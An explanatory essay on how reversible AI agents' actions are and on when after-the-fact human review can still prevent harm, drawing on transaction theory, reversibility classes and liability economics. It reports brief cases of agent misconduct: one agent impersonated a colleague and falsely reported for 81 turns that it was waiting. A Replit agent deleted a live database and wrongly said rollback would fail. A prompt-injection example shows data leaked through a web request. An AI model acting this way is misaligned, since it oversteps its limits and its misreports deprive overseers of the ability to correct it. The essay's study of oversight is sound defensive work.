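# Reversibility and after-the-fact review of AI agent actions

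## How AI agents act, and when a person can check what they do

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools. It can delete files, pay bills, send messages and release new versions of a program, and it can take a long series of such actions on a single instruction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". People who delegate work to an agent can approve or reject each action beforehand, or they can review what it did after it finishes. How much the later review protects them depends on reversibility, which is roughly whether anyone can still undo the action by then. Engineers have several methods for keeping actions reversible for longer, many of them older than AI agents.

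### From one instruction to a chain of tool calls

An AI agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. The agent changes things like a booking system or a bank account through tool calls, each of which is a request for a piece of software to do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that whoever builds the agent gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one accepts. The model's output can then include a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This loop normally ends when the model gives a final answer without requesting another tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same loop in five steps and includes issuing refunds among its example tools.

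A program always sits between the request and the operation, and it can pause, refuse or record the call. The agent's developer does not always control this program. For a few tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer usually sees the call only when it is complete.

Suppose the manager of a guesthouse types "clear out the old bookings" to an agent that has access to the booking system, a shared folder and the guesthouse's email account. The run might go like this:

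1. The agent searches for every booking from before 1 January and gets 412 records (it reads).
2. It saves the list as a spreadsheet in the shared folder (it writes).
3. It removes the 412 records from the booking system (it deletes).
4. It emails the guests on the list to tell them that their bookings are closed (it sends).

The manager meant past stays, but the agent searched by booking date, so the list includes nine people who booked early for a wedding next month. Nobody asked for the emails, though the instruction didn't rule them out. Each of the four calls looks ordinary by itself, but their effects are very different. The search changes nothing, the spreadsheet adds a file, the deletion removes records that may have no copy elsewhere, and the emails reach people outside the business.

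*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which had an administrator's login, renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions, and a reviewer would have had to find the only two that changed anything outside the agent, which were the renaming and the misdirected message.

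### Five places for a check

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safeguards that developers already put around agents and sorts them by when each one determines whether an effect may go ahead: before planning, at the tool call, during execution, before release, or after the effect. The guesthouse run passes through all five stages.

Before the agent has planned anything, safeguards can only act on text. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from developers and users over text in documents, and they run classifiers to detect hostile instructions hidden in those documents. Neither safeguard would help the wedding guests, because the manager's instruction is harmless and no list of bookings exists yet.

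The tool call is a concrete request to delete 412 particular records. Software can compare it with a list of permitted operations, or show it to the manager and wait for her approval. She would see the number of records but miss the mistake unless she opened the list and checked the dates of stay.

During execution, the usual safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's actions cannot reach real systems. If the deletion runs on a copy of the booking data, the real data survive. Chen and colleagues point out that isolation does not determine which results should leave the sandbox, so someone still has to decide whether to apply the deletion to the real bookings.

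Before release, automatic filters can scan the finished outgoing material for passwords or personal data, and a person can read it. The guesthouse error becomes easy to spot at this stage, because one of the emails tells a guest who arrives in three weeks that her booking is closed. If the agent has been working on the live system, the records are already gone, but the emails have not been sent.

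Recovery and audit come after the action has taken effect. By then the evidence is complete, including the guests' replies. The manager can restore the records if she has a backup, but she cannot recall the emails.

Chen and colleagues describe a general trade-off in when to check an agent's actions. An early check can block an effect before it does damage, while a later one has more actual behavior to examine but may come too late to prevent irreversible effects. Early checks are weak partly because the decisive evidence often lies in a combination of steps. In their opening example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they leak the key. The monitors they tested on records of finished runs identified risky runs, but only after the irreversible effect had happened.

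Giving a person more evidence also doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one call, while an operator who sees every call may miss the important one among hundreds. The manager with 412 records in front of her has the second problem.

### Screening and the other uses of review

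A person can decide on an AI agent's action before it takes effect (prior approval) or examine it after the agent has carried it out (after-the-fact review). Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction in *GoEX* between "pre-facto" and "post-facto" validation. They thought the later check was easier in many cases, because people find it harder to read code and predict what it will do than to judge a result. But they said that checking later requires either a way to undo the action or a prior limit on the damage it can do. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it.

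The same review can be both an after-the-fact check and a prior approval. A developer who reads an agent's code changes before customers get them is reviewing edits the agent has already made, and she is also deciding whether to approve a release that hasn't happened yet. Anyone who calls a review "after the fact" therefore needs to specify which action it follows.

Screening is narrower than review. A check screens an action if it can prevent the harm that action would cause. Prior approval can do this, even if people use it carelessly, because a refusal stops the action. Review after the fact has other uses that don't depend on stopping anything. Reviewers can find the cause of a failure, establish who was responsible, or correct the agent so that the next run goes better, for example by tightening a permission or clarifying an instruction. Wang and colleagues make the same separation in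 their framework for agent failures. They treat verification and recovery as two phases of a run, and place reading records, assigning ownership and updating policy in a separate phase called audit and governance.

Skill at explaining failures may not carry over to preventing them, at least when the reviewer is an AI model. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested models as reviewers of an agent's runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. In the first test, the model received a complete run, was told that it had failed, and had to propose one replacement action at a step of its choice. In the second, the model followed a run as it unfolded and could step in once, before a refund, a cancellation, an email or another irreversible action, with no information about how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, was among the best at the first task and the weakest of five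 at the second. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower in the second test, on a scale that reflects how much the intervention raised the agent's success rate. Hindsight probably explains part of that gap, but a person who has to stop an action lacks hindsight too. The first test also relied on rewinding the whole simulated world to just before the chosen step and letting the agent continue from there, which a real shop cannot do.

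After-the-fact review can screen an AI agent's action only if someone can still undo the action when the reviewer gets to it. Otherwise, the review may explain the harm or help prevent similar harm later, but it comes too late to stop the harm already done.

Suppose an agent edits a draft contract in a shared folder on Friday evening and drops the clause on late payment. On Monday a colleague compares the versions, notices the gap and restores the clause. If nobody has relied on the draft over the weekend, the mistake has done no harm, and her review caught it in time. But if the agent also emailed the draft to the client on Friday evening, the same review catches the mistake only after the client has had the draft for two days. She can write to explain, but she can't undo the first email. Zhu and Cai make the same point about agents that ask for permission too late. Once the agent has committed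 an irreversible action, they write, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

### Why review moves to the end of the work

Having a person approve every step in advance might prevent more harm than reviewing the steps afterward, but it would take a lot of time. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, the failed runs that they kept for their tests averaged 66 steps and 17 points at which the agent was about to do something they class as irreversible. At half a minute per step, a person would spend 33 minutes approving the steps of one task, or more than eight minutes if they checked only the irreversible ones.

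Agents also work faster than people read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face more intermediate steps than they can meaningfully review and develop "approval fatigue", in which they keep approving steps but stop paying close attention. Their approval still comes before the action, but it has lost much of its value as a check. Anthropic says the growing number of steps is a likely reason why people supervise complex tasks less closely. Its usage data also suggest that experienced users shift from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

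For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 who use coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, and reviewed its output afterwards, which was the step they talked about most. They rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suspect this is because developers assign small tasks that the agent finishes quickly, which leaves little to watch. One participant read and approved every line, while others took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. The sample is small and consists of heavy users who mostly review code, which a team can often still change before it reaches anyone. Their comfort with late review may not carry over to agents that send messages and pay bills.

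Besides saving time, reviewing an agent's work at the end can reveal failures that no single action shows. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, describes cumulative failures, which appear only across many actions taken together, so a person who judges each action separately can't see them. Wang and colleagues found a related problem in 95 failed runs, where the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, but the visible symptom appeared only after a further two-thirds of the run. The exact figures deserve some caution because an AI model, Claude, annotated the runs. A reviewer at the end can trace the whole course of such an error, but by then the agent has spent most of the run acting on it.

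Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and that people need to assess what the agent does while it runs, with interfaces that help them keep up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It calls for human decisions at points chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and it allows people to review actions in batches. To choose those points, a company has to know before the agent acts which of its actions someone could later undo.

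## What it means for an action to be reversible

Long before AI agents were given access to computer systems, database engineers had to work out which operations a computer could undo. In *The Transaction Concept*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1981) sorted actions into unprotected, protected and real ones. Later schemes for AI agents draw finer distinctions, but they still face the problem Gray described, that a computer can restore only what it controls.

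### Gray's three kinds of action

Gray was writing about transactions, which are groups of actions that must either all take effect or all leave no effect. A bank transfer, for example, takes money out of one account and puts it into another, and a crash between the two steps mustn't make the money disappear. If every step succeeds, the system commits the transaction, which makes its results final. If something goes wrong before then, the system aborts the transaction and has to clean up whatever it has already done.

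Unprotected actions need no cleanup if the transaction fails. One of Gray's examples is work on a temporary file, which the system can leave in place because nothing depends on it.

Protected actions, such as ordinary database changes, are those the system can undo and must undo if the transaction fails. Each time the system changes a value, it logs the old value and the new one. To abort the transaction, it works backward through the log and restores the old values.

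Real actions are those that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operations on physical devices, such as cash dispensers and airplane wings. A bank's computer can restore a customer's old balance because it has a record of the balance and controls the account, but it doesn't control the banknotes. Once the customer has walked away with them, restoring the old balance would only make the bank's records wrong. Gray illustrates this with the myth of Theseus, who unwinds a ball of string as he enters the Labyrinth, kills the Minotaur and follows the string out again. The string is a log that lets Theseus undo his entry, but he can't undo the killing. Because real actions can't be rolled back, Gray's systems postpone them until the transaction commits.

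Gray also counts the commit itself as a real action. A change to a booking is therefore easy to roll back while its transaction is open but can't be rolled back after the commit, even though the change is the same.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversibility

Once a transaction commits, the only way to alter its effects is to run another transaction. If an employer has underpaid someone, Gray writes, the remedy is a second payment. He calls this a compensating transaction and compares it to bookkeeping, where accountants correct an entry by adding a new one and never change the original.

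Restoration returns the affected system to the state it had before the action. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it, as a refund does. An action is irreversible if those responsible for it can neither restore the earlier state nor adequately compensate for the effect.

"Adequately" leaves room for disagreement, especially about who decides. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) allows a small remaining difference if the principal, the person or organization whose authority the agent uses, accepts it. That works well when the principal bears the loss, but less well when someone else does. The guesthouse manager may consider an apology to the wedding guests sufficient, while a guest who has already cancelled her flight does not. A company that judges compensation only by its own standards will count some harm to other people as repaired when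 it isn't.

### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. A version history, or a copy made before the action, must contain the full earlier state. The principal must already be able to restore that state without help from another person. The third requirement is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the others. For example, the guesthouse's booking system might keep a complete log of deleted records, so the manager can see what she lost, but allow only the software vendor to restore them.

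The researchers use these requirements to define five classes, which they apply to the tools that agents call. The table below gives examples from their register of tools, with the policy they suggest for each class in the last column.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Showing the code changes a programmer is about to save | Act without asking |
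| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen changed | Saving a new version in a project's history | Act, then notify a person |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Creating a new table in a database | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask each time |
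| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Running a command that overwrites database records immediately | Never act without a person's authorization |

After-the-fact review fits R1 best, because a person can still restore the earlier state after the agent acts. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class, and the researchers' software puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4. A company can move some actions to a lower class by changing its own setup, for example by saving a copy of a private file before the agent edits it. It can't do this for a disclosure, because a backup doesn't erase what an outsider has learned.

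R3 is less uniform than the others because it includes both recoveries that need outside help and all changes to access rights or passwords, even those an administrator could reverse in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this as a limitation.

The definitions also leave people room to disagree about ordinary tools. Sufi rated 148 tools from the draft register, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and matched the draft on 75 of them. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, Sufi kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to a worse one. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. Because this was one author's AI-assisted review, it doesn't measure the register's accuracy.

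### A ratio for a whole task

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is working. They argue that the agent can adapt only as far as it can undo what it has already done, and they classify actions by the structure of their effects.

In this scheme, idempotent actions, such as reading a file, don't change the outside world. (Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, which would include deleting a file.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse, a second action that returns the world to its earlier state, as deleting a new file reverses creating it. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result, as when a traveler cancels a ticket and pays a fee. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The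 scheme's examples of these are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

These four classes resemble R0, R1, R2 and R4. R3 has no counterpart because Zhai and colleagues ask whether an inverse exists, not who is allowed to run it. The two schemes also classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Each view suits some emails. A correction is enough if the first message gave the wrong arrival time, but it doesn't help a guest whose passport scan went to a stranger.

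Zhai and colleagues then define a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (number of available tools)

The guesthouse agent used four tools, which searched bookings, saved a spreadsheet, deleted records and sent emails. If the booking system has a working backup, the first three count as idempotent or reversible, so the ratio is 3/4. Without a backup, the deletion is irreversible and the ratio falls to 2/4, even though the agent, tools and instruction are the same.

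The ratio is based on the number of tools, not how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues infer from it that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. That inference would hold if agents used all their tools equally often, but the guesthouse agent might run fifty searches for every email.

Their own tests only partly support the ratio. A user revised the task midway, the agent undid whatever conflicted with the revision and continued, and an AI judge scored the outcome from 1 to 5. When the ratio was 1, the agent scored 0.19 points below one that had known the revised task from the start. The gap grew to 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, then narrowed to 0.44 at 0.25. Scores varied widely from run to run, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but whether any actions lacked an exact inverse seems to have mattered more than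 how many did.

### Whether anyone can know in advance

Zhai and colleagues describe the ratio as "known before execution begins". This was true in their tests because they simulated the tools and labeled each one with its class. Real tools are harder to label. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text in a plain text box. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the closed tab restored the text, but loading the page's address again gave an empty box. In Safari, neither method restored the text. Whether closing a tab permanently deletes the draft depends on the browser and on what the user tries next, so a ratio calculated from a list of tools can't tell us whether the draft is recoverable.

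*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, uses STRIPS, a formal language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects. It distinguishes between actions that one fixed sequence of steps can undo from every possible state and actions that such a sequence can undo only from certain states. Deciding whether an action belongs to the first group is NP-complete, even with a limit on the length of the sequence, so no known method answers every such question quickly as systems grow. This result assumes a complete description of the system, but a company's description may omit ordinary facts, such as that a backup job stopped running last month.

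One response is to check again just before each action. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a person write down in advance which tool undoes which, and under what conditions. Before the agent makes a change, their program looks at the current data, searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, and scores that sequence from 0 to 1. Compensation that involves a loss lowers the score, and an effect outside the system scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so the guesthouse emails would bring the run to 0, however many of its other steps the manager could undo.

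This is a better warning than an average, but it can also stop useful work. The version that Kang and colleagues tested, which blocks anything scoring below 0.8, improved average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of AI model and type of task. The program also doesn't test the undo steps by running them, so a wrong entry in the hand-written list can produce a high score for a recovery that fails.

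Reversing an action also has a cost, which can depend on the action's outcome. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calculates the cost of returning to the starting point after each possible outcome. In its example, a shopping agent orders an item in its cart. Every step has a cost of 1, except returning a delivered item, which has a cost of 10. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling the order, and the total is 12.

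Those totals assume that nothing goes wrong. The item may sell out before the agent can put it back in the cart, and the agent then has to search again. This can happen any number of times. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak guarantee from a strong one. An action is weakly reversible within a budget k if every outcome has some way back that stays within k. It is strongly reversible within k if the agent has a strategy that always gets back within k. Placing the order is weakly reversible within a budget of 12 but not strongly reversible within any budget. Putting an item in the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1. The researchers suggest that an agent without an acceptable strong guarantee may need to ask a person first.

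### Hard cases

Suppose the guesthouse agent posts a guest's phone number in a chat it shares with an outside cleaning firm, then deletes the post nine seconds later. If nobody saw the number, the deletion restored the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi would still put the post in R4, and both judgments can be right, because the class is a prediction made before the action, when nobody can promise that the cleaners won't look. Afterwards, the reviewer has to establish what actually happened, which may be hard because phones display previews and some chat services forward messages by email. If she can't find out, she should treat the number as disclosed.

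A full refund may not reverse a payment if it arrives too late. Suppose an agent pays a tenant's €900 repair bill twice on the 28th, leaving too little money for the rent due on the 1st. The repair firm refunds the second payment on the 4th, but by then the landlord has charged a late fee. The refund is an exact inverse in a model that tracks only the bank balance, but not in one that also includes the rent. The formal definitions don't determine which model to use, because they apply only once someone has specified what counts as the "state". Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund by itself doesn't show that the consequences are limited. Here, adequate compensation would have to cover at least the late fee.

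Some changes can be reversed only by somebody else. If the agent closes the guesthouse's page on a travel site and only the site's staff can reopen it, an inverse exists but the manager can't run it. Waghmare and Sufi would class the closure as R3 for her, though an employee of the site might restore the page in a minute. Gray saw the same difficulty in travel bookings, where a travel agent can't abort a booking once the airline has completed its part and has to submit a cancellation instead. Where no automatic remedy existed, he suggested that the program might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

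People can also be wrong about whether a loss is permanent. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces his post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether an action can be undone, and an owner who believed this one might not have tried a rollback until the old versions had expired.

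The opposite mistake is to trust an undo feature that reverses only some of an action's effects. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, tries to prevent what it calls "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". Before a rollback, the system shows the user which steps would be restored and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically.

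In the last case, two actions that each appear to change nothing can together leak data. An agent reads a file of door codes, then requests a web page. A web request includes an address, and an agent that has followed hostile instructions in a document can write the codes into that address, which gives them to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks the whole session to deal with this. Once the agent has read data, the software classifies any later call that could carry data out as R4, unless the company has approved every destination.

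The researchers applied this rule to records of earlier agent runs. It would have paused the agent in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A simpler rule that asked for approval only before writes would have caught 18. The stricter rule would have caught the other 11 only because it treats reading the web as a way for data to leave. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 runs without an attack. The result depends on how the researchers classified web requests, but it shows why classifying each tool separately can miss a disclosure.

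### Reversibility and severity

Whether an action is reversible depends on whether the environment holds a backup, how much time has passed, and who has to undo it. Time matters because orders ship and old versions expire. Since these conditions vary, the name of a tool doesn't determine whether its action is reversible, and a label such as "reversible" is useful to a company only if it specifies the conditions along with the action.

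Even a correct label doesn't show the company how much harm the action could do. A thank-you note sent to the wrong guest, for example, is irreversible but hardly matters. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace a judgment of severity, and Kang and colleagues say that their score measures recoverability rather than overall safety.

Canonaco and colleagues suggest treating an action as less consequential if an agent can reliably and easily undo it. That is reasonable when the harm lies in the state the action leaves behind, as with a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not when the harm can happen before anyone undoes the action. If an agent switches off a guesthouse's smoke alarms at midnight, the manager can switch them back on at seven with one tap, but the alarms won't warn anyone of a fire that starts at three.

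## Why review after the fact screens only what can still be undone

Undoing an agent's action doesn't always prevent its harm, as the smoke alarms show. The argument that a late review can't screen an action unless someone can still undo it runs as follows:

1. A check screens an action only if it can prevent the harm that the action would cause.
2. A review that takes place after the action can prevent that harm only by leading someone to undo the action.
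3. To undo it, a reviewer has to notice the problem, decide before the undo window closes, and have a recovery that works. (The undo window is the time during which someone can still undo the action.)
4. A review that lacks any of these therefore doesn't screen the action.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. It is also fairly narrow, since it doesn't imply that reviewing an irreversible action is pointless or that people who approve actions in advance do it well.

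### Letting the agent act first

Patil and colleagues set out much of this reasoning in April 2024, when people usually checked what a language model proposed before any software carried it out. In their example, a user asks an assistant with access to her email to send an important message to her boss, and it sends a sensitive one to the wrong person. If she had written the email herself, she would have seen the recipient's name before pressing "Send", but when an agent sends it, she may see only the consequences.

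They still preferred to check actions afterward, provided the actions could be undone or the possible damage was limited in advance. That limit depends on how much harm the user is willing to risk. For instance, she might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to her bank.

Patil and colleagues built a program, also called GoEX, to run the actions that a model proposes. When an agent calls an online service, the program looks in a table for a call that would reverse the action. If the table has no entry, the program prompts the model to write the reversing call and later records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that a reversal will work, and say it lets the model be "wrong at most once". One such error is tolerable if it leaves an unwanted message in a chat, but not if it destroys the only copy of a contract.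 Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls that they know how to reverse.

For databases and files, the program can use the versions and transactions that existing software provides, which is dependable but slower or uses more storage. Or it can have the model write an undo command and test it in an isolated container first. For databases, the model also writes the miniature database used in the test. If the model is wrong about the real database, it may therefore build a test that its faulty command passes.

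The program limits damage by looking for the name of a service in the user's request and supplying the login for that service only, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the bank. This wouldn't have helped the user whose email went to the wrong person, because her request required access to email. Patil and colleagues also give deleting a Slack message as an example of an undo, though someone may already have read the message.

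The paper describes a design and reports no experiments, so it has no data comparing people who judged results with people who judged code, or showing how often the model's undo calls worked or how soon reviewers looked. Patil and colleagues call their preference for judging results "somewhat philosophical". They write that tasting a cake is probably a better way to judge it than checking the recipe, but that with an audit report it may be better to check the process. The audit example shows a serious limit of judging results when agents do office work, since an audit report can look the same whether or not anyone examined the accounts.

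Even when results are easier to judge, the reviewer has to judge them in time. Patil and colleagues mention that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive after other work has come to depend on those actions.

### Does late review have to undo something?

Whether screening must be able to prevent harm depends on how the word is defined. People also use it for any inspection, and in that sense a review of last week's payments is screening even if the money can't be recovered. Under either definition, the review can't prevent that loss.

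The claim that late review works only by undoing actions is easier to dispute. Suppose the guesthouse agent emails next week's front-door code to a stranger. The manager can't recall the email, but she can still prevent the harm by changing the code that afternoon.

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) distinguishes three times at which a legal system can intervene: before an act, after the act whether or not it has done harm, and after the harm. Someone who shoots at another person and misses, for example, has acted without causing injury. An agent's mistake often comes some time before any harm, and a reviewer who steps in between the two may have more options than reversing the action.

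The argument therefore holds only if "undoing" includes any later step that prevents the harm, such as changing the code. This is broader than restoring the earlier state, but it fits what a reviewer needs to know. When an email has gone to the wrong person, she should ask what the recipient could do with it and whether she can still prevent that. Sometimes she can't. If the email contained a guest's medical details, the harm was done when the recipient read them.

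After-the-fact review is hard to do without a working recovery method and an open undo window, and it also needs someone to notice the problem. A company could set up its software to reverse every change that nobody confirms within a day, which would remove a bad change even if no one looked at it. But this system relies on prior approval, because each change is a trial until someone decides to make it final.

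In ordinary review, whether the reviewer notices a mistake depends on what she gets to see. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and anyone who relied on those reports would have missed both of its mistakes. The reviewer also needs authority to act. If she can see that a release is faulty but only another team can withdraw it, the undo window has to be long enough for her to reach that team.

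Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has provided ways to check an agent's actions or undo their effects. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, and recorded which safeguards each one clearly described. Forty described the tools through which the agent acts, and 37 described its logs or other monitoring. Only six described a check before a consequential action, four described a checker independent of the agent, and two described a way to undo or repair effects outside the agent. Another 38 mentioned recovery but gave too little detail. They didn't count retrying a failed task as recovery, because a second attempt doesn't repair what the first one did.

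These numbers don't measure how many agents have a working undo. One person did most of the coding, the sample favored technically detailed documents, and developers may have safeguards they don't describe. But a company choosing an agent has to start from such documents, which are much more likely to describe how to find out what the agent did than how to reverse it.

### How much of the loss remains

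A late review can fail at any of three points, and a simple formula combines them:

remaining loss = L × (1 − d × p × r)

Here L is the harm the action does if nobody intervenes, d is the chance that a reviewer notices the problem, p is the chance that she decides within the undo window, and r is the share of the harm that recovery removes. Because the formula multiplies d, p and r, the full harm remains if any of them is zero.

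Suppose an agent makes a mistake that costs $1,000. Reviewers notice 80% of such mistakes (d = 0.8), and a recovery in time removes 95% of the harm (r = 0.95). The review delay, which is the time between the action and the reviewer's decision, averages four hours and follows an exponential distribution. This means that half of the decisions come within about 2.8 hours, while a few take much longer. For an undo window of W hours, the chance of a decision in time is

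p = 1 − e^(−W/4)

| Undo window | Chance of deciding in time (p) | Share of harm removed (r) | Average remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | More than 0.999 | 0.95 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 0.632 | 0.95 | $520 |
| 30 minutes | 0.118 | 0.95 | $911 |
| Any length | Any value | 0 | $1,000 |

These are averages over many such mistakes. In a single case, the company loses either $50 or the full $1,000.

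The most useful improvement depends on whether reviews come too late or miss mistakes. With a 30-minute window, the average loss is $911. A reviewer who never missed a mistake would reduce it by only another $22, because she usually arrives too late, whereas cutting the average delay to 30 minutes would reduce it to $520. With a 48-hour window, almost every decision comes in time, and perfect attention would reduce the loss from $240 to $50. When nothing can be recovered, faster or more careful review doesn't reduce the loss from the action under review.

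Limiting the damage beforehand instead lowers L. If the agent can spend no more than $100 in total, the company can't lose more than $100, even if none of the spending can be undone. That is less than the $240 loss remaining after a good review of the $1,000 mistake.

The calculation assumes that the harm doesn't grow while the reviewer is away. This is reasonable for a wrong entry in an account that nobody consults, but not for disabled smoke alarms. If the recoverable share starts at 95% and halves every four hours, the average loss with a 48-hour window is about $551 instead of $240. A long undo window can then give false security, because the undo button still works after most of the damage is done.

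The formula also treats a reviewer's chance of noticing a mistake as independent of her speed. But a reviewer who hurries to meet a deadline may miss more, and people may watch an agent less closely because they expect to be able to undo its mistakes. Modeling the delay as exponential leaves out nights and weekends, when a window of several hours can pass with no one at work. The formula also omits the cost of the reviewer's time and of good actions she reverses by mistake. The dollar amounts illustrate how the conditions interact, and a company would have to estimate its own from its records.

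### What review can do about irreversible actions

The strongest reason to doubt the importance of reversibility is that reviewing actions is very useful even when people can't undo them. A review can improve later runs, stop a series of mistakes partway, and establish who owes compensation. Expecting a review can also make companies more careful.

Suppose an agent is about to send 200 wrong payments of $100 each, none of them recoverable, and a reviewer stops it after the tenth. Her review screened the series, because it prevented $19,000 of a $20,000 loss. But it didn't screen the first ten payments, and stopping the other 190 doesn't help the people who needed that $1,000.

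Whether a review can stop a series of payments depends on how fast the agent sends them. If it sends one every half hour, about eight go out during an average review delay of four hours. If it sends one every second, it finishes all 200 in just over three minutes. With the same exponentially distributed delay, the chance that a reviewer has decided by then is about 1.4%. A slower agent, or a pause after the first few payments, would leave payments that the same reviewer could still stop.

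Deterrence is a harder objection, because the prospect of review can prevent harm without undoing anything. A company that expects an inspector to read its agent's logs may set stricter permissions, and those permissions may stop a wrong payment. But when the inspector opens the log of a payment that did go wrong, deterrence has already failed for that payment, though her findings can make the threat of review more credible next time.

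Courts work in much the same way, and economists have studied when to rely on them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused, with regulation, which constrains their behavior beforehand. It identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

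Waiting to see whether an act causes harm can be better when nobody knows how dangerous it is. In his later work, Shavell gives the example of a live wire that somebody has left exposed. If the authorities don't know how likely anyone is to step on it, a penalty that depends on actual harm may work better than one for leaving the wire there, because the harm is evidence of the danger. Waiting can also cost less than constant supervision. A police officer in every car would prevent a lot of bad driving but would be absurdly expensive, so the law punishes bad drivers afterwards. People who let an agent run and read the results later save in a similar way.

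Liability loses its force when those responsible can't pay or are hard to identify. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works this out for companies that decide how much to spend on care. With liability alone, a company chooses the level of care that minimizes

cost of care + chance of an accident × q × min(h, y)

where h is the harm from an accident, y is what the company owns, and q is the chance that someone sues. From society's point of view, the company should weigh the whole of h. Suppose a small firm's agent could destroy client records worth $1,000,000, but the firm owns only $100,000 and has an even chance of being sued. It will take as much care as if the records were worth $50,000.

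Regulation doesn't depend on what the company owns, but the regulator in the model can't see how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator can set a somewhat lower minimum than it would without liability, because riskier companies will exceed the minimum to avoid paying for harm. But liability adds nothing if it is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum, and regulation adds nothing if companies expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

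The same division seems sensible for agents, with checks before actions that could do more harm than anyone could repair, and later review with liability for the rest. But the model is about parties who respond to the threat of having to pay. An agent owns nothing, so the threat has to fall on the people and companies that build it, configure it and decide to use it.

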